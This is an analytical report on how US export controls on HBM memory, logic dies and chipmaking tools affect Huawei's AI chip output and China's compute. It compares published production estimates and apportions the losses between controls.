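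ChinaTalk reports that its two authors worked separately and compared their totals only at the end. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because the demand-side total depends on assuming that 20 percent of the fleet is in use at any time. The demand-side author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which gives a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million H100e. That range covers almost the whole supply-side interval, so the two methods would have agreed about equally well if the true total were 2 million or 4 million. A rate as low as 20 percent also makes less sense for rented chips, which make up more than a third of the supply-side total, than for chips that Chinese companies buy and have to install.

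A Chinese government speech may offer a better check. According to a reader of ChinaTalk's supply-side article, the speech put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit result is close to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China.

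### How imports change the loss from the HBM control

If Chinese companies could have bought another 13 million foreign HBM stacks in 2026, Huawei could have made about 800,000 more H100e. The table shows how much of that loss would remain if China imported different numbers of H200s, counting each H200 as one H100e. The remaining loss depends on how many of the H200s replaced missing Ascends and how many of them Chinese companies would have bought anyway.

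| H200s imported in 2026 | Net loss if all replace Ascends | Net loss if half do | Net loss if none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800,000 H100e | 800,000 H100e | 800,000 H100e |
| 130,000, the upper estimate of actual sales | 670,000 H100e | 735,000 H100e | 800,000 H100e |
| 890,000, the full US allowance | None | 355,000 H100e | 800,000 H100e |

With the full allowance, imports could have cancelled the whole loss. With actual sales, they replaced at most about a sixth of it.

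The share of imported chips that replaces Ascends depends on why imports are limited. Chinese companies were short of compute in 2026, so if they had been free to choose, many would have bought every H200 and every Ascend they could get. In that case, the H200s would replace few Ascends. But if Beijing lets in foreign chips only to fill gaps in domestic supply, more Ascends would have meant fewer H200s, and nearly all the imports would count as replacements.

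Renting chips overseas could have reduced China's net loss further in 2026, since it remained possible for most of the year. It will be harder in 2027, when Huawei also runs out of stockpiled foreign HBM.

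## Why do the published estimates differ, and how wide is the uncertainty?

Published figures for Huawei's AI chip output range from 200,000 to more than 800,000 for 2025, and from 250,000 to 2 million for 2026. Much of the spread arises because some analysts count dies, some count finished chips, and some leave out chips with foreign memory. Shipment data support the high figures for 2025. For 2026, analysts still disagree about how many logic dies Chinese factories can make. Depending on the die estimate used, Huawei's actual output varies by a factor of about two, while the estimated loss from the HBM control ranges from almost nothing to more than 3 million H100-equivalents.

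### What each source counts

The lowest figure came from the American government. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as saying that production capacity would be "at or below 200,000", which makes the figure a ceiling. A month later, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that Huawei was aiming for 400,000.

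That September, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, described Huawei's 2026 targets of 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies. Together, these chips would use exactly the 1.6 million dies in the 2026 plan. The 2025 plan was for up to 1 million dies. Both totals include dies already in stock.

JP Morgan counted only dies from Chinese factories and converted them to a standard size of 700 square millimetres, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, counted finished chips in two scenarios published in December 2025. The median scenario follows what McGuire took to be the top of the range of public estimates, and the high scenario doubles it.

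The market research firm IDC counted AI chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited an IFP estimate in B300-equivalents. An expert hosted by Deutsche Bank said all Chinese companies together could ship 5 million chips, according to ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* (2026).

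Every figure in the table is an estimate of actual output, a plan or a forecast. None is an estimate of what China would have made without the controls.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, via Bloomberg Law | June 2025 | Huawei's capacity, in chips | 200,000 or fewer | None given |
| Huawei's target, via Blablová and Rahman | July 2025 | 910Bs and 910Cs | 400,000 | None given |
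| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Finished Ascends | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Huawei's plan, via Gulf News | September 2025 | Logic dies, including stock | Up to 1 million | 1.6 million (700,000 chips) |
| JP Morgan, via 3DTested | 2025 | Chinese-made dies for Huawei, at 700 mm² each | 600,000 to 650,000 | 800,000 to 850,000 |
| McGuire, median | December 2025 | Finished Ascends | 400,000 | 1 million |
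| McGuire, high | December 2025 | Finished Ascends | 800,000 | 2 million |
| IDC, via Khaleej Times | April 2026 | Huawei AI chips shipped | 812,000 | None given |
| IFP, via Feith | June 2026 | Huawei's compute, in B300-equivalents | None given | 62,000 to 160,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Finished Ascends | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Deutsche Bank's guest, via ProPakistani | 2026 | Chips from all Chinese companies | None given | Up to 5 million |

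### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

IDC's count of 812,000 is within 1 percent of Patel and colleagues' forecast, four times Kessler's ceiling and twice McGuire's median. Blablová and Rahman thought Huawei might miss its target of 400,000, because industry sources believed SMIC's yields were worse than the press reported. Huawei apparently shipped twice its target. Kessler's ceiling may be less wrong than it looks if it covered only chips with Chinese-made dies.

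McGuire called 800,000 chips double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published 805,000 three months earlier. The mistake seems to come from a misreading. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. In the original, 250,000 to 300,000 is the forecast for 2026. The 1.5 million also resembles the original's estimate that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, which is about 1.5 million chips, or 2.5 million dies. McGuire's figures don't match the September ones, but they may come from another SemiAnalysis estimate.

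The error barely weakens McGuire's main argument. McGuire calculated that even with 800,000 chips, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

Estimates that agree on the number of chips can also differ on total compute, because a 910B has about half the arithmetic speed of a 910C. Patel and colleagues expected 653,000 of the 2025 chips to be 910Cs. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned for about 300,000, including 100,000 reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. The mix forecast by Patel and colleagues equals about 580,000 H100e. If only 300,000 of IDC's 812,000 chips were 910Cs and the rest were 910Bs, the total would be about 435,000 H100e.

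Huawei's revenue fits the lower number somewhat better. Its AI chips brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At about $13,000 each, 653,000 910Cs would have brought in $8.5 billion on their own. Discounts or chips that Huawei kept for itself could explain the difference.

IDC's data also raise a doubt about China's total. Huawei shipped 49 percent of the 1.65 million Chinese AI chips that year, while Epoch AI credits it with about 80 percent of China's domestically produced compute. Both figures can be right only if the other Chinese chips were on average a quarter as fast as Huawei's. If they were half as fast, Huawei's share would be about two-thirds, and China's total would be 1.5 times Huawei's output instead of 1.25 times.

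### Can 300,000 and 1.5 million both be right?

Patel and colleagues expected at most 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, a fifth of Epoch AI's forecast. But they assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM and would not sell a chip with slower memory. Epoch AI's total includes 510,000 chips with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 750,000 with slower memory. The other 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and only these are comparable to Patel and colleagues' 300,000.

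The two forecasts agree even more closely on the amount of Chinese memory. Patel and colleagues expected 2 million stacks from CXMT, which would total 32 million gigabytes if each held 16 gigabytes, like those in a 910C. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 chips, at 96 gigabytes each with a fifth of packages failing, implies about 34 million gigabytes from CXMT. Epoch AI's model starts from SemiAnalysis's wafer figures, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

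McGuire's scenarios split 2026 production equally between the 910C and the Ascend 950. On that split, the median scenario is about 650,000 H100e and the high scenario is 1.3 million. Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 falls between them. IFP's range is lower, roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100e if IFP compares chips by arithmetic speed. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's forecast would be about 500,000, which is inside IFP's range, so the treatment of that chip could explain the difference between the two estimates.

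Huawei's reported plans also grew. In March 2026, two insiders said the company intended to ship about 750,000 950PRs that year, according to RTHK (2026). Adding these to the 700,000 chips in the September plan gives 1.45 million, close to the 1.5 million in the Wall Street Journal's report. But the 950PRs may have replaced part of the September plan rather than added to it, since the September report mentions only two types of chip.

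Huawei's expected revenue points to a lower total. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders it already had. At prices from early in the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's forecast would add $6.4 billion at its assumed price of $20,000 each. The 950PRs and 910Cs would therefore account for roughly all the revenue Huawei expected, though Huawei made its projection before the 950DT was due to go on sale and will use some chips itself.

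JP Morgan's estimate is much harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's. With a fifth of packages failing, making Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips takes about as much working silicon as 2.5 million of JP Morgan's standard dies. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply about a third of that. Leftover TSMC dies could fill only a small part of the gap.

The 2025 results cannot settle this, because Huawei had enough TSMC dies to ship 812,000 chips even if SMIC made very few. The 950PR is a better test. If Huawei ships all 750,000, those chips alone will have used more silicon than JP Morgan expected from Chinese factories all year.

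JP Morgan's forecast for Cambricon was too low. It expected the company to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, but IDC counted 116,000 Cambricon cards shipped. Some of those cards may have used smaller chips, or chips made elsewhere.

### Dies, stacks and chips

Several published numbers are wrong because they count dies as chips. In *invezz news on Huawei*, a post on a semiconductor forum, DanX reports Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies as 1.6 million chips, more than twice the 700,000 in the plan. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) describes TSMC's nearly 3 million Ascend dies as chips, although they were enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs.

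3DTested's article treats JP Morgan's die count as roughly equal to the number of finished processors. Each 910C needs two dies, so 800,000 to 850,000 dies would make at most 425,000 processors. According to the article, 2.2 million stacks of CXMT memory are also enough for up to 400,000 910Cs, but that many processors would need 3.2 million stacks.

AI Frontiers makes the opposite kind of error with memory by calling HBM stacks "dies". It expects Chinese companies to make about 7 million dies in 2026, enough for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each and a packaging yield of 70 percent. The 7 million must be stacks, because 7 million divided by eight, times 0.7, is 612,500. An eight-layer stack contains at least eight memory dies, so 7 million dies would make at most 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 working chips.

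Even the original sources contain errors. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies per month. At about 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies before subtracting defective ones, so millions per year would be a reasonable figure.

Production and shipments can also fall in different years. RTHK's sources expected mass production of the 950PR to begin in April 2026 and full shipments in the second half. If "mass production" meant starting the wafers, most of those chips would not be ready before December, given the eight-month production cycle that JP Morgan cites. The 950PR was on sale by September, so Huawei must have started some wafers well before April, but many of the 750,000 chips might still not ship until 2027.

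### Secrecy, shared sources and policy aims

Huawei has good reason to hide its output, because counts of its chips could expose suppliers that broke American rules. Most public information about its plans comes from unnamed sources, and Huawei did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about the 2026 targets. The company has also sent mixed messages. Reuters reported in June 2025 that its chief executive had accused the United States of exaggerating Huawei's achievements in AI chips, but by September Huawei was publishing a three-year plan to challenge Nvidia.

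Many estimates also draw on SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses its figures for CXMT's wafers, world HBM output and China's stockpile, and Grunewald and AI Frontiers rely on it in part. An error in one SemiAnalysis figure can therefore appear in several estimates that seem independent.

For the stockpile, for example, Epoch AI uses a figure of 13 million stacks, while 3DTested gives 11.7 million, which it attributes to SemiAnalysis. The lower figure is only 10 percent smaller, but most of the stockpile was gone by 2026, so using it reduces the number of 910Cs that Huawei could still make with the remaining stacks from 280,000 to about 176,000.

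The agreement between Epoch AI's estimate and the Wall Street Journal's is also weaker evidence than it seems. Half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips are 950PRs from Huawei's reported plan, and the Journal's total is also Huawei's expectation. If Huawei misses its 950PR target, both numbers will be too high. IDC's shipment data are a better check, although IDC's methods in the report that Reuters saw are not public.

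Most of these authors want a particular policy, but their aims push the estimates in different directions. The case for selling Nvidia chips to China is stronger if Huawei is strong. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by the House committee, the Trump administration considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 when it decided to allow H200 sales. Six months earlier, Kessler had given Congress a figure of 200,000 for 2025. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opposed the sales and doubted that China could make the 910C at scale.

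Supporters of stricter controls can also use high estimates. Patel and colleagues rejected the 200,000 figure as far too low and argued that SMIC's growing capacity made it urgent to keep HBM out of China. McGuire, who wanted to keep the controls, deliberately used high figures for Huawei, which makes the conclusion that Huawei trails Nvidia more convincing. Feith, by contrast, gave the Senate only IFP's low range for Huawei's compute.

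### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time in Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 H100e for 2026. The results are rough, and some ranges are wider than others.

| Input | Low case | High case | Huawei's output in 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | None | Four times Epoch AI's estimate | 760,000 to 1.25 million |
| Supply of logic dies | JP Morgan's estimate plus leftover TSMC dies | More than Huawei needs | 390,000 to 880,000 |
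| Smuggled HBM, 2025 and 2026 | None | Twice Epoch AI's estimate | 720,000 to 1.04 million |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 90% | 750,000 to 1.02 million |
| Huawei's share of HBM | 70% of the stockpile, 60% of CXMT's output | 90% of both | 760,000 to 1.01 million |
| Number of 950PRs | Half of Huawei's target | All of it | 690,000 to 880,000 |
| SMIC's yield on 910C-size dies | 20% | 40% | No change if SMIC has enough wafers |

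Estimates for Chinese HBM have one of the widest ranges because of timing. Without Epoch AI's corrections for the pace of growth and the production delay, the same wafer figures would give four times its estimate. The high case now looks very unlikely, given CXMT's slow start. If some of the unattributed HBM that Downing described is foreign, the smuggling estimate should rise and the CXMT estimate should fall, so the total might barely change.

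Packaging yield has a more than proportional effect on how many chips Huawei can make from its stockpiled memory. A lower yield means that Huawei wasted more memory in 2024 and 2025, and that it can make fewer working chips from what remains. The leftover stockpile would supply 150,000 working 910Cs in 2026 at a yield of 70 percent, and 410,000 at 90 percent.

SMIC's yield has little effect on actual output as long as SMIC can give Huawei more wafers. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) puts the yield of N+3, the process used for the Ascend 950, at around 20 percent. At that yield, Epoch AI's 1.07 million 950-type chips would need about 8,000 wafers a month. SMIC could probably supply that many, but TrendForce also reports strong competition for N+2, SMIC's more reliable process.

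At a yield of 20 to 40 percent, JP Morgan's low estimate of dies for 2026 implies that Huawei's AI chips get only about 2,300 to 4,500 wafers a month, compared with the 20,000 that Patel and colleagues allow.

Epoch AI's own intervals imply similar overall uncertainty. At their extremes, Huawei's compute is at most 6 percent of Nvidia's, which would be about 1.4 million H100e if Nvidia's output matched the median forecast. A range of about 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e covers most serious estimates for 2026.

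### The larger uncertainty about the loss

Better shipment data will narrow that range, but it will help much less with estimates of forgone compute. IDC's count for 2025 supports the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make, but it is not evidence for the 1,175,000 they thought Huawei could have made with enough HBM. The higher figure depends on how many dies SMIC could have supplied for the chips Huawei didn't build.

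Estimates of SMIC's Ascend die output differ widely. For 2025, Patel and colleagues put it at about 2.5 million dies, roughly four times JP Morgan's estimate. Their 2026 estimate of 5 million chips would require at least 10 million dies, about 12 times as many as JP Morgan expected.

The table shows how this affects the estimated loss from the HBM control in 2026. The third column is a counterfactual in which Huawei can buy all the HBM it can use and every other control stays in place. On JP Morgan's figures, Huawei could make about 580,000 Ascend 950s from Chinese dies and at most 120,000 910Cs from leftover TSMC dies.

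| Supply of logic dies | Output with the HBM control (H100e) | Output with enough HBM (H100e) | Forgone compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan | 390,000 | 390,000 | About none |
| Grunewald's median | 880,000 | 2.7 million | 1.8 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 880,000 | 4.1 million | 3.2 million |

If JP Morgan is right, extra HBM would make Huawei's chips better at generating text but would add almost no arithmetic capacity, because Huawei would have no spare dies to pair it with. SMIC's yield and the share of its wafers that go to AI chips therefore matter far more for estimating lost compute than for estimating actual output.

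The range would still be wide even with perfect knowledge of SMIC's factories, because the two larger loss estimates also assume that Huawei could have bought far more HBM than was probably for sale. Nobody can observe how much memory Samsung would have sold to China, or at what price, because the control prevented that market from existing.

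## Which stage's control has cut China's compute most?

Lifting the ban on HBM sales would probably have added more chips to Huawei's 2026 output than lifting any other single control. The difference is much smaller when measured in arithmetic speed, because denser logic dies could have roughly doubled the compute Huawei got from the memory it already had. Since 2019, the limits on chipmaking tools may have reduced China's compute by more than the HBM ban has, but nobody has calculated the loss from those limits. The controls affect one another, so adding up their separate losses does not give the total.

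### Lifting one limit at a time

The scarcest input limits how much compute China can produce, so an analyst who models lifting one control at a time will attribute the whole gain to the control on that input and none to the others.

The following example is an illustration, not an estimate. It uses Grunewald's median of 9.4 million good dies for 2026, either 7 million or 2 million HBM stacks, and a packaging yield of 70 percent. Every chip is a 910C, with two dies and eight stacks. Lifting the memory limit means Huawei can buy all the HBM its dies need. Lifting the die limit means its die supply doubles to 18.8 million, a number chosen only for the example.

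| Limit lifted | Chips, starting from 7 million stacks | Gain | Chips, starting from 2 million stacks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 million | | 0.18 million | |
| Memory only | 3.29 million | 2.68 million | 3.29 million | 3.12 million |
| Dies only | 0.61 million | None | 0.18 million | None |
| Both | 6.58 million | 5.97 million | 6.58 million | 6.41 million |

With 7 million stacks, the gains from lifting the memory limit alone and the die limit alone total 2.68 million chips, but lifting both limits together adds 5.97 million. The other 3.29 million chips need both extra memory and extra dies, so lifting only one limit doesn't add them.

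The one-at-a-time figure is still the right one for some decisions. If the US government were considering lifting only the HBM ban, the relevant figure would be the 2.68 million chips. But the figure is a poor guide to how much each control matters in general, because if memory became plentiful, the same test would attribute the whole reduction to dies.

### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, gives credits that do add up. The analyst lifts the limits in every possible order, notes how much each one adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. With two limits there are only two orders:

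credit for a limit = (gain when lifted first + gain when lifted second) ÷ 2

| Order, starting from 7 million stacks | Credit to memory | Credit to dies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory first, then dies | 2.68 million | 3.29 million |
| Dies first, then memory | 5.97 million | None |
| Average | 4.32 million | 1.65 million |

Memory accounts for 72 percent of the loss. If the calculation starts from 2 million memory stacks, memory accounts for 4.76 million chips, or 74 percent, and dies again account for 1.65 million.

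These credits assume a supply of memory that Huawei could hardly have obtained. Making 6.58 million 910Cs would take 75 million stacks, well over a third of all the HBM the world is likely to produce in 2026. If China instead bought 13 million more stacks once the ban was lifted, Huawei would probably get 10.4 million of them. It would then have 17.4 million stacks, enough for 1.52 million chips, and would need only 4.35 million of its 9.4 million dies. Doubling the supply of dies would add no chips, whether it happened before or after the ban was lifted, so memory would get all the credit for the 0.91 million extra chips.

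Averaging over the 24 possible orders of the four controls also requires an estimate for each of their 16 combinations, and analysts have published figures for very few of these. No one appears to have published the full calculation for China's chips.

### Better dies with the same memory

The example counts chips and treats all dies as equal, but the controls on foundries and tools also reduce the compute in each die. Better dies would give Huawei more compute even if its memory supply did not grow.

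The next table counts each 910C as 0.79 H100-equivalents, the value implied by Epoch AI's forecast. It assumes that TSMC's denser process would double the compute in each die.

| Dies | 7 million stacks | 17.4 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| As they are | 0.48 million H100e | 1.20 million H100e |
| With twice the compute | 0.97 million H100e | 2.41 million H100e |

Better dies alone add 0.48 million H100e, more memory alone adds 0.72 million, and the two together add 1.92 million. The gain from each depends on which is added first. Averaged over both orders, memory contributes 1.08 million and dies contribute 0.84 million, or 56 and 44 percent of the total. If Huawei had only 2 million memory stacks, better dies alone would add just 0.14 million H100e, because there would be so few chips to put them in.

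The gap between the gains from better dies and more memory is just as narrow in Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's actual output. Doubling the compute in all 1.5 million Ascends would add 880,000 H100e in 2026, slightly more than the 800,000 Huawei could have gained if China had bought 13 million more memory stacks. The 880,000 figure is probably too high, because it depends on Huawei getting enough capacity on the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

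For generating text, the HBM ban was clearly the more costly of the two, since denser dies add almost no memory bandwidth.

It is also hard to attribute the weaker dies to a single control. Huawei would have needed relief from both the 2020 rule and the 2025 due-diligence rule to order better dies from TSMC. If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines in 2019, it might now be making dies similar to those better ones.

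### Memory or tools?

Patel and colleagues make the strongest case for memory. In September 2025 they forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year, and they argued that China has no domestic AI chip industry without foreign HBM. They estimate that Huawei will make 4.7 million fewer 910Cs in 2026 for lack of HBM, which is about 3.7 million H100e.

That loss is about 16 percent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Even with enough memory for all 5 million chips, Huawei would make only about a sixth as much compute as Nvidia. The 3.7 million estimate changes only the memory controls and leaves the others in place, so it attributes the whole loss to memory. It also assumes that Huawei could buy far more HBM than was probably for sale.

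Memory is also the limiting factor for 2026 in Grunewald's model. Epoch AI calls HBM "the key bottleneck", but it assumes this in its forecasts through 2028 without testing it against the supply of dies. Both sources use memory figures from SemiAnalysis, so neither is fully independent of it.

The market provides some separate evidence. Popa cites people who told Reuters in October 2026 that Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report from The Information that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT. Huawei reportedly told customers that most of the memory in that chip would come from Samsung and SK Hynix, which cannot legally sell it to China.

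A Shenzhen broker quoted in the same report said one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the four stacks in the smaller 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than 40 percent of the $37,000 Huawei was quoting for a card in September. By comparison, the two TSMC dies in a 910C cost about $350.

Buyers bid up the price of whatever limits production, so such a large difference suggests that memory is much scarcer than dies. The comparison is rough, because TSMC charged that price for dies in 2023 and 2024, and a spare die could be worth far more in 2026. Memory also became more expensive worldwide. Many smuggled stacks crack or warp when workshops remove them from decoy chips, which raises the price of the ones that survive.

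Those who rank controls on chipmaking tools first mostly consider a longer period. IAPS calls access to these tools "the key variable" that could let China catch up in AI. In AI Frontiers, Miller compares today's SMIC with a hypothetical SMIC that had been buying EUV machines since 2019.

*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, calls the tool controls "the single biggest constraint" on China's progress in chipmaking. By McGuire's count, China was two generations behind the leading manufacturers in 2019 and three behind in 2025, or five behind counting only the processes it can run without a shortage of capacity. McGuire also estimates that a factory with only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, which were first sold in 2004.

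This is good evidence that China's manufacturing has fallen further behind, but a gap measured in generations does not show how many chips China has lost. Part of the gap comes from TSMC's own progress, which would have continued without the controls.

In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) call logic the most consequential of China's bottlenecks and the hardest to replicate, but they also expect China's existing DUV machines to be able to print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wanted for 2026. So memory could limit this year's output even if logic is the hardest part of the industry to rebuild.

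| Source | What it puts first | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Memory | Ascends that Huawei cannot finish | 2025 and 2026 |
| Grunewald | Memory | Compute that China acquires | 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Memory, then weaker chips | Huawei's gap with Nvidia | 2026 to 2028 |
| McGuire | Tools | Generations behind the leading manufacturers | 2019 to 2025 |
| Miller | Tools | SMIC's position if it had been able to buy EUV | Since 2019 |
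| IAPS | Tools | Whether China could catch up | No fixed date |

Lifting the memory controls could also raise output much sooner than lifting the tool controls. If Huawei has spare dies, it could turn newly bought HBM into chips within months. If the Netherlands had allowed EUV sales in January 2026, SMIC would still have had to install the machines, develop a process and raise its yield, so Huawei would have gained almost nothing that year. Lifting the same ban in 2019 would have given SMIC seven years to do that work. Access to memory could therefore help Huawei most now, even if access to tools would have helped China most since 2019.

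Sources also disagree about how many AI dies China can make, even for the same year. Tom's Hardware lists factory capacity alongside HBM as a major bottleneck, and TechInsights doubts that SMIC's newest process can make large AI dies at a workable yield. If they are right, Huawei may have few spare dies even in 2026, and lifting the HBM ban alone would add much less compute than Patel and colleagues calculate.

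### How tool limits add to the memory shortage

Not all of China's memory shortage can be attributed to the HBM ban. Chinese companies are short of memory because they cannot buy enough abroad and because CXMT cannot make enough at home, and the tool controls affect CXMT directly. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links the company's decision to both the memory shortage and restrictions on importing critical equipment.

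CXMT has plenty of ordinary memory wafers. Patel and colleagues estimated that less than half of its capacity would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks. But in September 2025, CXMT had not installed the equipment needed to convert ordinary production lines to HBM. Patel and colleagues thought well-designed sanctions could slow the conversion "massively".

The controls on chipmaking tools may not have had their full effect yet. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has probably stockpiled enough tools to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would have trouble expanding production and moving to newer generations of HBM. In 2026, CXMT's low yield and its preference for making ordinary memory probably limit its HBM output more than a shortage of tools does.

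Lifting either the HBM ban or the limits on memory tools could relieve the same shortage, so adding up their separate effects overstates the total loss. But the total is too low if we add up the separate effects of the controls on dies and on memory.

In the earlier illustration, if better tools raised CXMT's yield from 25 to 70 percent, Huawei would have 19.6 million stacks instead of 7 million and could make 1.72 million chips, a gain of 1.10 million. Lifting only the HBM ban would add 2.68 million chips, if Huawei could buy all the memory it wanted. Separately, these gains total 3.78 million, but lifting both controls would add only 2.68 million because Huawei would run out of dies. Averaging each control's gain when lifted first and when lifted second gives 2.13 million chips for the ban and 0.55 million for the tool limits.

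McGuire similarly argues that the United States can restrict China's supply of advanced chips only as long as China cannot make them itself, so controls on finished chips depend on controls on chipmaking tools. Likewise, a ban on HBM sales would have little effect on China's compute if CXMT could make as much HBM as Huawei needed. A calculation for a single year leaves out this dependence on tool controls because it treats CXMT's current abilities as fixed.

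### Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's compute output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It splits the gap into three factors that multiply together: how many memory wafers each company can draw on, how much working HBM each wafer yields, and how much compute each company pairs with a gigabyte of HBM. The table combines the first two as usable HBM.

| Nvidia as a multiple of Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
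|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total compute | Nearly 200 | About 100 |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2026 but kept its own chip designs, it would have enough memory to make almost 9 million H100e, up from about 120,000. If it kept its own memory supply but matched Nvidia's compute per gigabyte, it would make only 320,000. By 2028 the two changes would have similar effects, with the extra memory giving about 11 million H100e and the better chips 9 million.

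Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's main constraint is shifting from memory supply to chip performance. The shift is weaker for memory bandwidth, where the difference in HBM supply in 2028 is still almost four times as large as the difference in bandwidth per gigabyte.

Huawei may still have enough logic dies in 2028. Chinese memory is forecast to support just under 1 million H100e of Huawei's output that year, or about a million Ascend 960s if each is twice as fast as a 950. The two chips use the same SMIC process, so doubling the speed might take twice as much silicon. If a fifth of packages fail, SMIC would need roughly 5,000 to 7,500 wafers a month, depending on yield. Even the lowest estimates of China's advanced capacity are higher than that, so memory could still limit the number of chips, unless Huawei used its spare wafers to pair more logic with each gigabyte of memory.

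The breakdown cannot measure the loss from any one control. It compares Huawei with Nvidia, so the figure of 73 also reflects decades of investment by South Korean memory makers, Nvidia's large share of world supply and CXMT's commercial choices. It also counts only Chinese HBM in Huawei's supply. If the United States lifted its ban and Huawei bought 10 million stacks from Samsung, Huawei could make many more chips, but the ratio would change only if Nvidia got less memory as a result.

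Nvidia's design choices also affect the figures. Much of its forecast output for 2028 is a chip called Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI assumes will have 256 gigabytes of memory, though reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If Nvidia sold only that chip and its speed stayed the same, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte could range from about 2 to 12 times, even if China's output did not change.

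### How the scarcest input has changed

The stage that limits Huawei has changed as controls took effect and stockpiles ran down. The entries for 2027 and 2028 are forecasts.

| Period | Scarcest input for Huawei | Main controls behind it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | Advanced logic dies | TSMC ban and tool limits | Huawei's die bank eased the shortage towards the end |
| 2025 | Unclear, perhaps memory by the end of the year | HBM ban | Huawei seems to have kept a large stock of HBM for 2026 |
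| 2026 | HBM | HBM ban, with some effect from tool limits | SMIC may have few spare dies |
| 2027 | Probably HBM | HBM ban and tool limits | CXMT's expansion and the amount of smuggling |
| 2028 | Probably still HBM, with weak dies costing more | All three | Huawei may choose to use more logic per gigabyte |

A control can therefore cause a large loss in one year and a very small one in another, even if the rule stays the same. The HBM ban, for example, should reduce China's compute much more in 2027, after Huawei's stockpile runs out, unless smugglers or CXMT can replace that supply.

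If CXMT expands as planned, the loss from the HBM ban should eventually shrink, while the loss from weaker dies grows.
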